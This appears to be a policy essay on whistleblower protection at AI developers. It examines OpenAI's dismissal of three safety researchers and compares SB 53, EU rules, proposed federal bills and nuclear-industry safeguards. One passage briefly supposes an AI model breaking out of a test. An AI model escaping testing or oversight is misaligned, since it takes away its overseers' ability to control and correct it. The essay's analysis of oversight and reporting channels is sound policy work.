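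The three researchers received different explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says managers told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked designs. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had received access for a recruitment task and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

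On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They denied being the source of the article and wrote that they had acted within the company's mission and "the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said directors and senior executives had known about their contacts with outside groups. Most of the letter was about the future. They asked OpenAI to carry out its plan to bring in outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and let its safety researchers keep talking to the rest of the field. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also quotes a request that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and where the limits are.

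OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said the company would be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and that safety debates there were often highly critical. They agreed with the letter that preserving readable reasoning needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. They added that the company generally keeps employment matters private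 and did not think a public exchange would be productive.

Both sides accept that OpenAI's own inquiry came before the dismissals, that the researchers had been in contact with outside safety groups, and that some of the Signal chats were set to disappear. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in the industry. The sides disagree on whether the contacts were authorised and whether any confidential information left the company. Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

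Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация* (in Bulgarian) points out that OpenAI has not published the results of the investigation or said which rules the researchers broke. Nobody outside the company knows what the further breach of trust was. It is also not public whether other employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, which would be among the most useful facts for judging the case.

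### Weighing the two accounts

The fact that all three researchers were outspoken about safety is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. The leak concerned a technique that makes reasoning harder to read. Anyone looking for the source of the leak would start with people who worked on readable reasoning and discussed it with outsiders, and those people were bound to be critics of the technique. Even a fair inquiry would therefore have started with much the same names as an unfair one.

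Open criticism had also been common. Wang wrote that 1,385 other people had signed the petition she signed, and guessed that signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI developers. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. If criticism alone led to dismissal, OpenAI would probably have dismissed many more people. This supports the company's account but also fits the researchers' claim that the norms changed suddenly.

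However, a company with evidence of a serious leak could have told each person in writing what they had done. Korbak and Balesni describe reasons that closely resemble their assigned work, and the spokeswoman's remark does not make clear what Wang did wrong. OpenAI may have legal reasons for its silence, and publishing accusations against former staff would also draw criticism. Still, the remaining employees have to decide what is safe to do based only on what they have heard.

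OpenAI's security investigations team ran the inquiry, which the company described as internal, and neither side has mentioned any outside review. Security investigators are suited to tracing leaks, but they do not normally assess whether a dismissal would discourage others from raising concerns. At Millstone, the owner set up a board to assess this before reprimands and dismissals took effect. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might have done something similar, since its members are directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety decisions. The committee received the researchers' letter only after they had lost their jobs.

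On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. Constantin reports that their letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. Individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer.

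Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, and two co-authors argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. Their argument assumes that the researchers' account is right. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, so the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside assessment has not come true.

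The terms of those agreements may matter more to potential reporters than the fact that they exist. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's staff may discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and must keep a record of formal conversations. An employee who wanted to tell Apollo about a problem could hardly do so without the company knowing. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR because it considers those details too likely to leak. Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but Balesni and Korbak's concern was about architecture, so an employee at either company with the same worry would find it hard to discuss in any detail with an outside assessor.

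Korbak said in October that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, and employees who were not afraid had no particular reason to contact him. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's similar worry that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening. OpenAI could measure how widespread this fear is by having an outside body run a survey with deniable answers, like the one in Bangladesh. The company has thousands of employees, so such a survey could detect a fairly large change in fear, but without an earlier survey for comparison it could not show that the dismissals had caused the change.

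### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to give AI developers' employees specific protection. It bans retaliation against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

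Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If someone accuses an officer or director, the company does not share that report or its response with the accused.

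The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A release evaluator qualifies, but an engineer who builds the training software and notices that someone skipped a test may not. An outside contractor would not qualify either. In the weld example, such a rule would protect the quality assurance auditor but not the technician. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law covers nearly all employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

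The list of protected recipients is also short: the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood are not on it. OpenAI's three researchers would probably have counted as covered employees, and SB 53 might protect what they said to their managers about dangerous designs. It would not protect what they said to Greenblatt merely because it concerned safety.

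Where the act does apply, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employer could not rely on a general reference to a breach of trust, because it would have to say what the breach was.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised and cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show that almost nobody outside a company can establish whether a dismissal was retaliation.

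SB 53 does not specify who inside the company should investigate. A developer could send every anonymous report to the head of research and still comply if it sends the updates on time and reports to the directors every quarter.

### European rules

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 requires employers with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors and former employees. Each member state decides whether organisations must accept anonymous reports.

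The EU's AI Act extended the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, with legal protection due to apply from 2 August 2026. Whistleblowers can also report directly to the authorities. In November 2025, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. This channel is the closest equivalent in AI to a regulator's own allegation desk, and the Office's staff can request documents from developers.

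These rules protect people who report breaches, so an employee who thinks a lawful model is dangerous has to identify an obligation that the company has broken. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained about this gap. The EU's code of practice partly fills it by expecting companies that sign it not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, but the code is voluntary. A European ban on retaliation may also be of little use to someone with an American contract and manager, and most of the people who build the leading models work in California.

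### Bills in Congress

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its most important feature. They point out that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

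Their example is an employee who foresaw that one of OpenAI's models might break out of a test and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would give that person any protection. Under California's threshold, the employee would also need grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack was serious but came nowhere near 50 casualties.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, adding protection for contractors. Congress has passed that bill every year for decades, usually in December, so the amendment has a better chance of becoming law than a separate act. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They praised the bills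 for protecting internal as well as external reports and for preventing companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, but still saw gaps.

Other federal proposals could remove some of the existing protection. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. By his account, it would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents, which would undo most of the AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He does not say whether it would also override those states' protections for employees. Even if it did not, part of SB 53's protection would lose its purpose, because the act covers employees who report breaches of its own requirements, and companies could not breach requirements the bill had overridden.

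### What a nuclear worker has

A technician at an American nuclear plant can report a bad weld directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has inspectors permanently based at every operating site. The inspectors know the equipment, can enter the plant uninvited and can order it to produce records. The NRC tries to protect the technician's identity, and the technician does not have to prove that 50 people might die. If the plant retaliates, a separate federal law, which also covers contractors' employees, lets the technician complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement and back pay.

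| | California, SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | US nuclear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | AI employees; the defence bill version adds contractors | Employees of plants and their contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of EU law | Substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law | Nuclear safety concerns and violations |
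| Main outside recipient | State Attorney General | AI Office and national authorities | Federal authorities | NRC |
| Internal channel | Compulsory for large developers, with anonymity | Compulsory from 50 workers | Not compulsory | Expected, not compulsory |

The last row is an exception to the general pattern, because large AI developers have a stricter duty to provide a channel than reactor owners do. The NRC only encourages employee concerns programmes, while California requires a channel and monthly updates, which no nuclear regulation requires. However, reactor owners have a regulator that can visit, interview staff and ask why they have stopped using the programme, as the NRC did at Palisades.

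California's Attorney General has lawyers and can sue, but has no engineers stationed at AI companies. An employee who reports that a test was inadequate would probably have to explain what the test was for. The Attorney General's staff would then need to find experts who understood the test, many of whom work for the company or its competitors.

The NRC can also respond before anyone proves retaliation. After a dismissal that might frighten other workers, it can write to the plant's owner and ask what the company is doing to prevent a chilling effect. The owner must then answer to a regulator with power over its licence, even if the dismissal was justified. After OpenAI's dismissals, the nearest equivalent was the letter from 20 members of Congress.

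Nuclear workers who suffer retaliation can still face slow and costly litigation, and so could AI employees under the same law. But AI employees would have a concern channel that neither the company nor its research leaders control.

### The five tests

The table applies the tests to the people who handle reports. Anthropic's column follows its policy of October 2024.

| Test | OpenAI's misalignment framework | Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy | Internal channel under SB 53 |
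|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Safety and alignment leaders, inside the research organisation | Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive | Company decides |
| Unedited findings | The same leaders; the public sees selected facts | The officer, who summarises for the board | Company's investigators; directors receive reports quarterly |
| Scope and access | What models do | Breaches of the safety policy | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, from covered employees |
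| Closing or publishing | Technical staff decide | Officer investigates; no duty to publish | Company closes the case, with monthly updates to the reporter |
| When overruled | No appeal described | Directors, if the report concerns the officer | Attorney General or a federal authority |

SB 53 does best on the last test because it names an outside authority and protects employees who report to it. It is also the only one of the three that requires directors to be given the reports themselves at fixed intervals, although the company's investigators can still decide how to describe their findings.

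All three leave the career test largely to the company. A developer could improve on this without waiting for Congress by having an outside firm receive the reports and requiring a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who had made one. The committee would sometimes approve a dismissal, since people who raise concerns can also leak secrets or do their jobs badly. Other employees would at least know that someone outside the security team and the research leadership had looked at the evidence.
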